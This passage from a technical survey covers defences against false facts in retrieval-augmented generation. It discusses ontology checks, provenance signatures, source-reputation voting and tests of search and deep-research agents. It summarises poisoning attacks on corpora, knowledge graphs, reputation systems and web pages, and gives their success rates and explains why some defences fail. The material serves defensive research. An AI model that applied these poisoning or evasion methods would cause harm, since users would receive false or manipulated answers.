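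Most of the curated ontology's catches and false alarms came from the same rules. Checking only whether things belonged to the right class caught 3.1% of wrong answers and flagged 0.6% of correct ones. Adding rules about which classes each relation can connect raised those rates to 8.0% and 8.8%. The full check also required the ontology to list every term in the query, which accounts for the remaining catches and false alarms. Two annotators reviewed 32 of the false alarms and agreed that 17 came from terms missing from the ontology and 11 from treating missing information as a violation.

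Published rules can also conflict with the data they describe. UniProt's ontology allows only one value for each of five properties that have two values in some records, including 3,859 citations. An operator should therefore run an ontology's rules on the graph itself before using them to judge answers, because a rule that trusted records break will produce false alarms.

The simplest check was whether the query returned anything. It caught 79.2% of the artificial errors, more than any single ontology did, with no false alarms. But it caught only 2.5% of real wrong answers, because the agents' wrong queries nearly always returned plausible results. Tests that use only artificial errors can therefore make both kinds of check look much better than they are.

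A false alarm doesn't always do harm. When the curated check flagged an answer, the agent got a message explaining the problem and one more try. It corrected 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers and spoiled only 1.0% of the flagged correct ones. The main drawback was the extra computation, a median of about 66,000 tokens per flagged answer.

### Why a well-typed false fact passes

The triple (Tarn Street Bridge, opening date, 1937) breaks no type rule, because the bridge is a structure, structures can have opening dates, and 1937 is a year. A rule allowing only one opening date would help only if the graph also contained 1931, and then a lookup would find the contradiction anyway.

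Orzechowski and colleagues measured this weakness by replacing values in correct queries with others of the same type. The curated ontology caught 3.1% of these errors, the data-derived one caught 5.8%, and the masked model-written ones caught none. None of these ontologies caught any of the 245 changes of meaning, such as asking for the largest value instead of the smallest. Annotators also examined real errors that had passed every check and found that, in most of them, the agent had followed the wrong relations or searched too widely or too narrowly.

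A language model acting as judge was better at spotting these errors because it also read the question. It caught all 41 changes of meaning it was shown. But when the agents acted on its flags, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Poisoning a graph built from the corpus

Some RAG systems use a language model to extract a graph of entities and relations from the corpus and write a short description of each. This approach, often called GraphRAG, helps with questions that require facts from several documents. Because the graph comes from the documents, an attacker can change it by adding text to the corpus.

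Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, studied an attacker who could add text to the corpus but had no access to the existing documents, the graph, the retriever or the generator. They began with the older PoisonedRAG attack, using GPT-4o-mini and about 300 questions in each of four subjects:

| Subject | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
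| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

*Attack success rate. GraphRAG here is Microsoft's system, and LightRAG is a lighter alternative.*

Building a graph weakened the attack for two reasons. The model sometimes dropped or corrected a false statement when it read the statement alongside accurate text. The retriever also favoured well-connected entities, while planted facts tended to have few connections.

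The researchers then tested an attack designed for graphs. It targets relations that several questions depend on, so one false relation could spoil many answers. The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time and remained effective against three defences, which relied on the model's own knowledge, reworded the questions, or looked for inconsistencies in the model's written reasoning. The consistency check is understandably weak, because a model that reasons correctly from a false relation will reach a false answer without contradicting itself.

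*KEPo* (2026) describes another attack on these systems, in which planted text presents a false fact as an update to an older one. A detector that looks for contradictions would have trouble with this, because genuine updates also contradict older facts.

Attacks were less successful in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), which planted false values in a LightRAG system for real UK building regulations. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and wasn't a refusal. With five planted passages per question, the ordinary text attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and the graph attack on 22. Liang and colleagues found the opposite order. The strict definition of success probably explains some of the difference in rates. The questions also differed,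 since many building rules give a single value in a numbered paragraph, while Liang and colleagues' questions required several connected facts.

The same thesis found that removing a document's passages may not remove its content. In one test, a filter withheld the text of a genuine amendment, but the amendment's wording still reached the generator in 14 of the 16 measurable cases. This happened because LightRAG had copied the wording into the graph's descriptions, which don't record their source documents. An operator who deletes a planted page should also rebuild the parts of the graph that came from it.

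Low attack rates in the thesis could also be misleading, because every defence that checked the answer against its cited evidence refused 69% to 80% of the questions under attack. These defences lowered clean accuracy by up to 74 percentage points.

### Planted triples

An attacker who can edit the graph doesn't need to write any pages. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who could read a graph and add up to 20 triples per question, but couldn't change or delete existing ones. The new triples used only entities and relations already in the graph. The attacker had no access to the question-answering system and didn't know the correct answers. Each question came with its own section of Freebase, averaging about 4,200 triples.

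These are the results for four systems on WebQSP, a set of 1,628 questions that people wrote:

| System | Complete answer correct: before | After | Top answer correct: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 45.8% | 8.9% | 79.6% | 48.5% |
| GCR | 44.3% | 34.5% | 78.5% | 69.1% |
| G-retriever | 31.9% | 25.9% | 64.5% | 59.6% |
| SubgraphRAG | 51.3% | 27.5% | 76.7% | 66.2% |

Many of the questions have several correct answers, and one false entry makes a complete list wrong. The drop in top-answer accuracy therefore better shows how often a user would be misled. By that measure, RoG was much more vulnerable than the others.

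In the two systems where the researchers examined retrieval, at least one planted triple reached the generator for more than 90% of questions. RoG's own generator was a version of Llama 2 7B, a small model, but replacing it with larger models, both now old, didn't solve the problem. The share of complete answers that were correct fell from 41.3% to 8.9% with GPT-4 and from 41.9% to 11.8% with DeepSeek-V3.

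The planted facts would often pass an ontology check. For example, one triple added to the graph listed Italian as a language of Chile. Chile is a country, Italian is a language, and countries can have several languages, so neither a type rule nor a limit on the number of values would flag it.

Comparing a fact with others nearby in the graph can reveal contradictions. If a graph lists two people as sisters, for example, a triple that makes one of them the other's parent must be wrong. Jwa and colleagues built a check that learns such patterns, and it caught 83% to 100% of the contradictions they inserted. The check works only if the other facts form a second path between the same two entities. In the compact sets of facts that their system selected for questions about Freebase, just 2.5% of the facts linking named entities had such a path.

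The check also raised many false alarms. Where a second path existed, it flagged 27.6% of the facts not confirmed to be errors. Its AUROC on natural errors was 0.52, barely better than guessing. When the researchers replaced a fact that a WebQSP question needed, the system gave a wrong answer without detecting the problem 43.1% of the time.

### Errors and shared ancestry in the reference graph

A lookup in a curated graph relies on the graph being right. Wikipedia gives some idea of how often a large public reference contains errors. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used a search agent to check 700 random facts from English Wikipedia for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. The agent flagged 44, and people confirmed 23. The researchers conclude that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's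 facts contradict another fact there, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%.

The actual error rate could be higher or lower than 3.3%. When two pages disagree, one of them may be right, so some of the 3.3% are true. But the method can't detect a false statement that no other page contradicts, and the agent will have missed some contradictions.

Many contradictions involve dates and other numbers. In a larger collection of contradictions from Wikipedia, 54.7% involved numbers, and 42% of those were off by one. History had the most contradictions of any subject. This makes lookups less reliable for dates, which they otherwise handle best. If a graph gives 1930 for the bridge and an answer gives 1931, the error could easily be in the graph.

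The contradictions also affect test questions based on Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking benchmark, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia. A checker that finds the conflicting evidence could be marked wrong. Software can't yet detect these conflicts reliably. The best automatic system that Semnani and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 75.1%.

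Wikidata and Wikipedia sometimes disagree. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the example of Makran Medical College, whose founding year was 2015 in Wikidata and 2017 in Wikipedia. A disagreement at least alerts the operator, but agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems, because editors and bots have copied many facts from Wikipedia into Wikidata. If a retrieved page and Wikidata both took a date from Wikipedia, the lookup adds no independent confirmation.

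Anyone can edit most of Wikidata, so a forger who publishes a false page about the bridge could change its Wikidata entry as well. An operator can guard against this by using a copy of the graph that predates the retrieved pages. The forger would then have to make the edit in advance and hope that nobody corrected it before the operator made the copy. But an older copy lacks recent facts and may contradict a correct answer about something that has since changed. When a question concerns events after the copy's date, the operator should investigate a contradiction rather than reject the answer outright.

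### How to score an absent fact

The effect of an absent fact depends on the relation and on the graph's coverage. Let $c$ be the share of true facts of a given kind that the graph contains. For a relation that allows several values, a true claim is absent with probability $1 - c$, while a false claim is almost always absent. By Bayes' rule, absence therefore changes the odds that the claim is true to

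$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (1 - c)$$

Suppose the operator thinks it 70% likely that Mary Holt helped to design the bridge. Her absence from the graph lowers that probability to about 19% if the graph contains 90% of the designers of similar bridges, but only to about 65% if it contains 20% of them.

For a relation that allows only one value, the operator learns nothing from a claim's absence from the graph, however good the coverage. Under the lookup rule, the bridge's opening date counts as absent only if the graph has no opening date for it. That is equally likely whether the answer's date is true or false, so the odds don't change. The calculation assumes that false claims are no more likely than true ones to concern subjects missing from the graph. A forger who chooses obscure subjects breaks this assumption, but the operator would have trouble estimating by how much.

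The value of $c$ should come from facts similar in age and prominence to the one being checked. A graph may list the designers of nearly every famous bridge but hardly any footbridges, and it may cover almost none of last week's events. Measuring coverage takes some work; for *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), two annotators had to check by hand whether Wikidata's lists of values were complete. Without such a measurement, the safest choice is to leave the score unchanged and tell the reader that the graph has no record of the fact. Counting absence as failure would penalise the new and obscure facts that people often use retrieval to find.

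Ordinary software should assign the "absent" result where possible, because language models tend to label a claim as supported or contradicted even when the data can't settle it. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on checking claims against 80 real databases. More than half scored below 55%, and both open and commercial models had trouble identifying claims that the data couldn't settle.

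An operator can also look for other evidence about a fact that is missing from the graph. Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*, tested an agent by hiding each triple from its graph searches. Half of the triples were true, and half were false but had the right types. The agent, which used Qwen3-Max, could examine related facts in the graph, Wikipedia and the web. It judged 87.1% of triples correctly on a set from Freebase and 93.6% on a set from Wikidata.

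Without Wikipedia and the web, its accuracy fell to 75.7% and 80.5%. Older methods that score a triple only by how well it fits patterns in the graph did no better than chance on the Wikidata set, where the entities were new to them. Much of the evidence about new facts therefore has to come from web pages, which a forger can also publish.

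## Signed provenance and source reputation

A forger can write anything on a page but can't easily publish it under someone else's name, so an operator can check who issued a page and give more weight to issuers with a good record.

### How a signature identifies the issuer

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string called its hash. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who issued the document.

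A digital signature does. The issuer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. To sign document $d$ at time $t$ under the name $s$, the issuer computes

$$h = H(d), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(h \,\|\, s \,\|\, t)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\sigma$ is the signature and $\|$ joins pieces of data. Anyone can use the public key to test whether $\sigma$ matches $h$, $s$ and $t$, but only someone with the private key can create $\sigma$. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, signs a certificate stating whose public key it is.

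Content Credentials is an open standard for signing media files, published by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A verifier's main steps are:

1. Compute the hash of the file and compare it with the signed hash.
2. Test the signature with the public key.
3. Check that the certificate comes from an authority on the verifier's trust list.
4. Check when the issuer signed the file, and whether the authority has revoked the certificate.

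C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, also covers signed statements about the file's history and any earlier files that went into it.

Suppose the council signs its archive page, which says that the Tarn Street Bridge opened in 1931. If someone changes the year to 1937, the page's hash changes and the signature check fails. The generator can copy the council's signature into an answer, but the signature matches only the page that the council signed. An outsider without the council's private key can't make it match other text either.

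The generator can still misreport a signed page, because the signature covers the page and not the answer. RAG software also splits pages into passages, which have different hashes from the whole page. The software therefore has to verify each page's signature before splitting the page, and store the result with every passage.

### What a valid signature leaves open

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that valid provenance doesn't prove that content is true. Readers still have to decide how much to trust the signer. If the owner of the travel guide gets a certificate and signs the page that gives 1937, the valid signature shows only that the travel guide issued the page. A signature on the council's own page would also be valid if the page contained a typing error.

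Signatures also don't show whether a document is current. If the council signed a page giving the bridge's weight limit and later lowered the limit, anyone could republish the old page and the signature would still match. The time-stamp would show the page's age, but only if the software checks it.

A signature is only as reliable as the protection of its private key. Young and colleagues conclude that ordinary offline cameras and recorders can't provide high-confidence provenance unless they have secure hardware. Certificates under version 2.3 of the C2PA standard can indicate how secure the signing device or software is. C2PA (2025) notes that its specifications define how tools should create and check credentials, but not how companies implement them. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski (2026) calls the standard promising but advises against relying on it yet for financial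 disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

### Text and the unsigned web

Content Credentials began with images, audio and video, and support for text has lagged. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that the standard covered text only in formats that can hold metadata, such as Office documents and PDFs. Watermarks, which hide a detectable pattern in the wording, are a poor substitute because paraphrasing can remove them.

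Coverage has since improved, at least in the specification. C2PA already allowed publishers to store credentials separately for formats such as plain text. Version 2.4 defines three ways to embed them in the text itself: as invisible characters, as a labelled block in structured files, or as a tag in a web page. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes a library that supports all three.

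Some RAG systems strip invisible characters from documents before indexing them, because attackers can use those characters to hide text. This could easily destroy credentials made of invisible characters, so operators who strip them should check for a credential first.

Most web search results are probably unsigned. HTTPS authenticates the site during the download, but the saved copy contains no proof of where it came from. The operator can record the page's address, the download time and a hash, and can at least use the hash later to check whether the stored copy has changed.

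A missing signature is weak evidence against a page, because most honest publishers don't sign their pages and platforms can strip credentials from files. Young and colleagues warn that people could wrongly discredit authentic media that lacks provenance. A system that searches the open web would have very few sources left if it rejected everything unsigned, so most operators will need rules for unsigned pages.

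### RAGShield and the insider

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a defence for government services that answer questions about subjects such as taxes and benefits. When a document arrives, the software strips hidden text, computes a hash and checks the signature. It also records a trust level, from 1.0 for laws and official regulations to 0.1 for unsigned documents. The signature covers the hash, source name and time, but not the trust level, so someone could change a stored level without invalidating the signature. The software should therefore take the level from the operator's own list.

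An early version ranked documents by

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} \times \tau^{\alpha}$$

where $\tau$ is the trust level and $\alpha$ sets how much trust matters. With $\alpha = 1$, an unsigned page with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.09. An agency publication with a trust level of 0.8 and a similarity of only 0.5 scores 0.40. This makes life harder for a forger, but it can also put a barely relevant official page above an unsigned page that answers the question.

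Patil tested this version on 500 passages from Natural Questions, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The prototype only simulated the digital signatures.

| Attacker | No defence | Signature check only | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
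| Insider who also knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5% |

*Attack success rate.*

The signature check stopped every outsider but no insiders, because an insider's document is correctly signed. A better signature scheme wouldn't help. Investigators can still use the signature afterwards to see whose key was used to approve the false document.

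Patil also argues that if a share $p$ of the corpus has valid signatures, an outsider's success rate can be at most $1-p$ times what it was without the defence. This doesn't follow if the system still accepts new unsigned documents. PoisonedRAG needed only five planted texts per question in a corpus of millions, so signing nearly all the legitimate documents would hardly lower the attacker's chances. Ranking documents by trust might lower them, but Patil's argument doesn't rely on ranking.

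The full version caught insiders' new documents by comparing their vectors with those of trusted documents on the same subject. This worked less well when the corpus already contained false documents, and attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time when 10% of the corpus was false. The check also skipped documents already in the corpus, which is why attacks that edited them succeeded. Checking them might not have helped, since the edits changed a single number and the original and edited documents' vectors had an average similarity of 0.9964.

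### Comparing the numbers themselves

The current version of RAGShield therefore compares numbers directly:

1. As documents arrive, software extracts each numerical claim, such as a standard tax deduction of $15,000, and adds it to a registry with its source.
2. When a question comes in, the software extracts the claims from the retrieved passages and looks them up in the registry.
3. If a figure conflicts with the other sources, the software replaces the passage with the most trusted one that gives the consensus figure.

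The software also keeps a calendar of expected changes, such as the tax figures that the US Internal Revenue Service publishes each autumn. A person reviews any change made at another time. This is sensible because genuine updates can otherwise look like attacks.

If $k$ sources report a figure, the correct value keeps its majority as long as the number of compromised sources is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{k-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

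The brackets mean rounding down. Three or four sources can tolerate one compromised source, and five can tolerate two. A majority vote among passages has the same limit if the passages all agreed before the attack. But here each source gets one vote, so an insider gains nothing by uploading the same figure ten times under one name.

The sources have to be independent, however. If three agency websites take a figure from one database, an insider who edits the database changes all three. As Bara's proof implies, software that has access only to the three pages can't always detect this.

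Patil tested the current version of RAGShield on 2,742 real IRS passages, and it detected all 430 altered figures. Reimplemented defences that compare vectors missed about 82% of them. In an end-to-end test using altered passages, TinyLlama-1.1B, a very small model, answered none of eight questions correctly without RAGShield and seven with it. The eighth failed because the software didn't recognise $185.00 and $185 as the same amount.

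The perfect detection rate depends on the software being able to read the altered figures. In a separate test, attackers who knew the defence got 43 of 139 altered claims past it. All 43 used number formats that the extraction software couldn't interpret, so a better extractor might fix much of this problem.

Another test put false values in the registry, with three sources per figure. The detection rate was 83.3% with zero or one poisoned source, 87.5% with two, and 45.8% with all three. Detection can still work with two poisoned sources because any disagreement among the three can reveal that something is wrong, whichever side has the majority. But the majority matters when the software picks a replacement, so with two poisoned sources it could well pick the false figure.

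This approach works better for tax rates than for the opening date of the Tarn Street Bridge. Each tax rate appears in several official documents and changes on a known schedule. The bridge's opening date appears in perhaps two independent records, so the approach fails if either one is compromised.

### Scores from a committee

A committee of experts can also judge a document before the system uses it. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) proposes a system that stores the experts' combined scores on blockchains, which are shared records that nobody can secretly alter. This system is unrelated to the earlier defence of the same name, which groups similar passages.

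Each expert gives a document a score from 0 to a maximum, $S_{\max}$. Cryptographic methods keep each score secret while proving that it came from a registered expert, lies within the allowed range and isn't a second vote. This makes it harder to bribe or threaten experts, because nobody else can see how they voted. A separate group of computers adds up the hidden scores without seeing any of them, and the document's credibility is

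$$w = \frac{\text{sum of scores}}{n \times S_{\max}}$$

where $n$ is the number of registered experts. The system ranks documents by a weighted sum of credibility and similarity to the question, and publishes enough data for anyone to repeat the ranking.

The formula divides by all registered experts, including those who haven't voted. With ten experts and a maximum score of 10, a document has a credibility of 0.3 if three experts have given it full marks and the other seven haven't voted, or if all ten have given it a 3. An operator should also look at the number of votes, or new documents will seem unreliable when most experts haven't read them.

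Liu and colleagues state that "Scores ≠ Truth", since a high score means only that the committee endorsed a document, which may still be incorrect. They don't claim to protect against poor judgement or a committee in which too many members collude. The blockchains show whether someone has tampered with the scores, but a false document that honest experts approve will still have an untampered high score.

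The evaluation measured speed and tamper detection, but not whether answers became more accurate or poisoning less successful. Combining 100 votes took about 1.1 seconds, and this happens before any user asks a question. The cryptography therefore seems practical, but the experts' time will probably be the bigger constraint, since a committee could review a hospital's treatment guidelines but not the open web.

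Liu and colleagues also describe two systems that secure other steps. Proof-Carrying Answers attaches a signature to every passage and drops any claim whose supporting passages fail verification. VeriRAG lets a search service prove that it got the top-k passages by faithfully searching its stated corpus. For a 37-gigabyte dataset, the proof took 96 seconds to produce and 3 seconds to check. VeriRAG would stop a service from swapping in its own passages, but not from searching a poisoned corpus.

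### Weighting votes by reputation

Most sources have neither a signature nor a committee's score, but an operator may be able to estimate how often each one is right. ReliabilityRAG uses search rank as a rough guide. RA-RAG (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*) estimates reliability from the sources' answers to a set of test questions.

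RA-RAG retrieves documents from each source separately and has the model answer from that source alone. It discards answers that the documents don't support, groups answers with the same meaning, and picks the group with the largest total weight:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_u \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = u), \qquad v_i = N w_i - 1$$

Here $N$ is the number of sources, $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer from source $i$, $w_i$ is that source's estimated reliability, and $v_i$ is its weight. The term $\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = u)$ is 1 if source $i$ gave answer $u$ and 0 otherwise.

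In one test, RA-RAG asked six sources when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Three gave no answer, and the others disagreed:

| Answer | Estimated reliability | Weight (6 × reliability − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| November 2018 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| November 2017 | 0.89 | 4.34 |

A plain majority vote picks 2018, two to one. With weights, 2018 gets 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and 2017 gets 4.34, so RA-RAG correctly picks 2017.

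RA-RAG estimates each source's reliability without an answer key. It starts by weighting all sources equally and holds a vote on each test question. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning answers. RA-RAG then recalculates the weights and repeats the vote until the weights stabilize.

This worked well in the researchers' tests. With Llama 3 8B and nine simulated sources, each either 10% or 90% reliable, plain voting got much worse once more than four sources were unreliable, while RA-RAG held up well. In another test, GPT-4o-mini checked real claims against Google News. The estimated reliability was 0.18 for one politician, compared with 0.17 from human fact-checkers, and 0.54 for another, compared with 0.61. For a breaking-news account on X, the estimate was 0.66, compared with 0.74 from the fact-checkers, and there was less news coverage to check its posts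 against.

RA-RAG can also save computation by consulting only the four most reliable sources that have an answer. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### How a coalition captures reputation

Learning reliability from agreement fails when the agreeing sources collude. Suppose a forger controls four of the seven sources that answer every test question. The three honest sources always give the true answer, and the forger's four always give the same false one.

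In the first round, the false answer wins every vote by four to three, so the forger's four sources get a reliability of 1 and the three honest ones get 0. With seven sources, the new weights are 6 and −1, which widens the false answer's lead to 24 against −3. Further rounds change nothing.

Algorithms that estimate the truth and the reliability of sources together are known as truth-discovery algorithms. In *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026) tested four well-known ones:

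- **TruthFinder** trusts sources whose claims other trusted sources support.
- **CRH** gives more weight to sources that stay close to the consensus.
- **CATD** also takes into account how many claims a source has made.
- **ACCU** uses Bayesian statistics to estimate each source's accuracy.

One dataset contained bookshops' listings of books and their authors. The researchers added fake sources that all gave the same wrong author for each of 100 books:

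| Method | 1 fake source | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 49% | 39% | 33% | 26% |
| TruthFinder | 53% | 47% | 12% | 1% |
| ACCU | 53% | 53% | 29% | 6% |
| CATD | 55% | 55% | 42% | 10% |
| CRH | 58% | 59% | 59% | 23% |

*Share of books with the correct author.*

All four algorithms beat a plain vote when there was one fake source. With ten, they all did worse than a plain vote because they gave the fake sources extra weight for agreeing with each other. When the fake sources each gave a different wrong author, the algorithms' accuracy stayed between 53% and 58% regardless of how many there were, so the harm came from coordination, as it does with planted passages.

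Maguluri and colleagues derive a rule for when the algorithms fail. The number of fake sources needed is roughly

$$k^* \approx \rho \, h_{\text{top}}$$

where $h_{\text{top}}$ is the largest number of honest sources that give the correct answer in the same form, and $\rho$ is close to 1. The median for the books was four, which fits the sharp drops at five and ten.

The rule fits less well on a second dataset, in which 20 people labelled each of 1,000 items as one of two sentiments. The median item had 14 correct labels, but ACCU and CATD fell to 0% with only ten fake labels per item. A likely reason is that the rule does not account for honest mistakes. An item with 14 correct labels already has six wrong ones, so ten fakes bring the number of wrong labels to 16. A forger may therefore need fewer identities than the rule suggests.

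With five fake labels, however, ACCU reached 100%, better than with one. Because the fakes were always wrong and there were only two possible labels, their votes probably helped to identify the right answer once the algorithm had rated them as unreliable. Learned reputation can thus be a good defence against a small coalition but do harm against a large one, and an operator may not know which they face. The tested version of ACCU didn't check for copying between sources. Doing so might have let it withstand a larger coalition.

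An alternative is to base reputations on records that predate the attack. The researchers' own system, KNDB, used the bookshops' listing histories and the labellers' results on a separate qualifying test. New identities started at a lower rank and could never outvote a high-ranked source. KNDB's accuracy stayed at 63% for the books and 92.7% for the labels, regardless of the number of fakes.

A forger can get around this by earning a good record first. Maguluri and colleagues acknowledge that a fake labeller could pass the qualifying test, or a fake bookshop could publish accurate listings, and only then start lying. The same tactic works against learned reputation, since a source that answers all of RA-RAG's test questions correctly gets the highest possible weight. Hwang and colleagues also warn that if someone hacked a reliable account, RA-RAG would keep treating it as reliable until the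 next update.

### What each forgery costs

There is little data on what these attacks cost in money, but they clearly differ in what the forger has to obtain:

| The forger's means | What it requires | Checks it can defeat | What might still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new page | A website and a little time | Existence, quotation, support | Low trust for unknown sources |
| An aged domain | Buying an old site, or publishing accurately for a long time | Site age, track record | A required signature from a known issuer |
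| A stolen key | Access to one issuer's signing system | Signatures, until revocation | Comparison with the issuer's own site |
| A compromised publisher | An employee's help, or control of a trusted account | Signatures and reputation | Comparison with other publishers |

A forger can easily make new pages in bulk, so counting pages offers little protection. Aged domains take longer to accumulate, and the forger needs one for each vote. But the forger can reuse the same domains for many questions until someone notices, which reduces the effort per question.

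A thief who steals an issuer's signing key can sign false documents until the issuer finds out and has the certificate revoked. Verifiers that rarely update their revocation records will keep accepting the forgeries after that. C2PA explains that trusted time-stamps can show whether a document was signed while the certificate was valid, which limits the damage revocation does to honest documents. The issuer also has to work out when the theft happened so that verifiers know which documents to reject.

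A compromised publisher is the hardest case, because the page, the signature and the reputation are all genuine. The forger may need to change only one number on one page. An operator can defend against this by requiring agreement among several publishers with separate staff and records. With three publishers and a majority rule, the forger must compromise two. If all three must agree, the forger must compromise all three to get a false answer accepted, but only one to stop the system from answering.

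## Tests of search and research agents on false web pages

Most of the experiments described so far gave a generator one fixed set of passages. Search agents, such as deep research products and chatbots with web search, can run more queries and open other pages, so they might find evidence against a false page that a simpler system would accept.

### One bad page among real search results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, hidden instructions, advertising, bias and harmful advice. In each case, a user asks an ordinary question. The first search returns five real pages and one unreliable page that a language model wrote for the test. Any later searches return only real pages. A judge model then decides whether the answer shows the harm the unreliable page was meant to cause.

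The researchers tested 17 models in up to three setups. The highest attack success rates came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now old:

| Setup | All five risks | Misinformation only |
|---|---|---|
| One search, using the user's exact question | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| The model chooses whether to search, up to three times | 77.8% | 90.6% |
| Deep research, with repeated planning and searching | 57.4% | 77.2% |

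Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with a rate of 4.6% in the second setup, so the choice of model mattered even more than the setup. The researchers kept a test case only if its page had already misled Qwen3-8B, another small model. The rates are therefore useful for comparing systems, but they don't show how often bad pages mislead real users.

In a sample of 8,933 highly ranked results from real searches, 4.3% came from content farms or similar sites. Turning on search changed the agent's yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. Users may not notice the problem, since a judge model in the second setup rated answers slightly more helpful when the search results included the bad page.

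### Why extra searches helped

Deep research seems to have helped GPT-4.1-mini mainly because it searched more. Dong and colleagues compared agents that could stop early with agents that had to use every search available:

| Setup | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, may stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Simple agent, must use every search | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
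| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use every search | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

*Attack success rate with GPT-4.1-mini.*

Raising the search limit did not help the simple agent because it usually stopped after a few searches. When it had to use every search it was allowed, it did better than the deep research agent. An operator could therefore set a minimum number of searches.

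However, the bad page appeared only in the first search, so every later search added real pages alongside it. An attacker whose pages also appear in later results could remove much of this benefit.

### False conclusions in research reports

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, documents that argued for a false conclusion. They tested the agents on 100 research tasks, running each with three large open models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just quoted or refuted it.

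No report reached the false conclusion without the false documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. The rate rose only to between 58% and 61% with two to five. A single document may have been enough because some of the conclusions concerned a method or finding that doesn't exist, so genuine pages would rarely mention it, let alone deny it.

The researchers also varied how the documents looked and when they reached the agent:

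| What varied | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Apparent authority of the institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
| Position in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
| When the agent received it | Before research 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before the final report 85.5% |

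*Averages across the six combinations of agent and model.*

Timing had the largest effect, probably because an agent that receives a document at the last moment has no chance to find evidence against it. To address this, an operator could require at least one more search after the agent adds an important source. The effects of authority and style are worrying because both are easy to imitate. Search position hardly mattered, which weakens the case for defences that rely on rank. However, these agents read ten results per search, and an answer system that reads only the top few could behave differently.

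Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The rate was much lower, at 8%, for institutions with low authority. The researchers had to supply the documents as local files, which the system may treat differently from web pages.

The two defences tried on DeerFlow were a prompt telling the agent to treat information as unverified until it found corroboration, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

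| Defence | Adoption rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Prompt | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Intern-S1-Pro did slightly worse with both defences than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation. A checker with a separate search index might do better.

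### Pages that anyone can edit

An attacker can comment on or edit some pages that already appear in search results, instead of getting a new page into them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) that research agents often retrieve the same Reddit threads and videos for many differently worded questions on a topic. Across 176 questions, user-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved.

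The researchers simulated an attacker who could promote an invented product or service by adding about 13 words to one such page. They changed only the text that the agents received, not the real web. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model.

| Agent | Retrieved the edited page | Cited the page | Named the attacker's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% |
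| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% |
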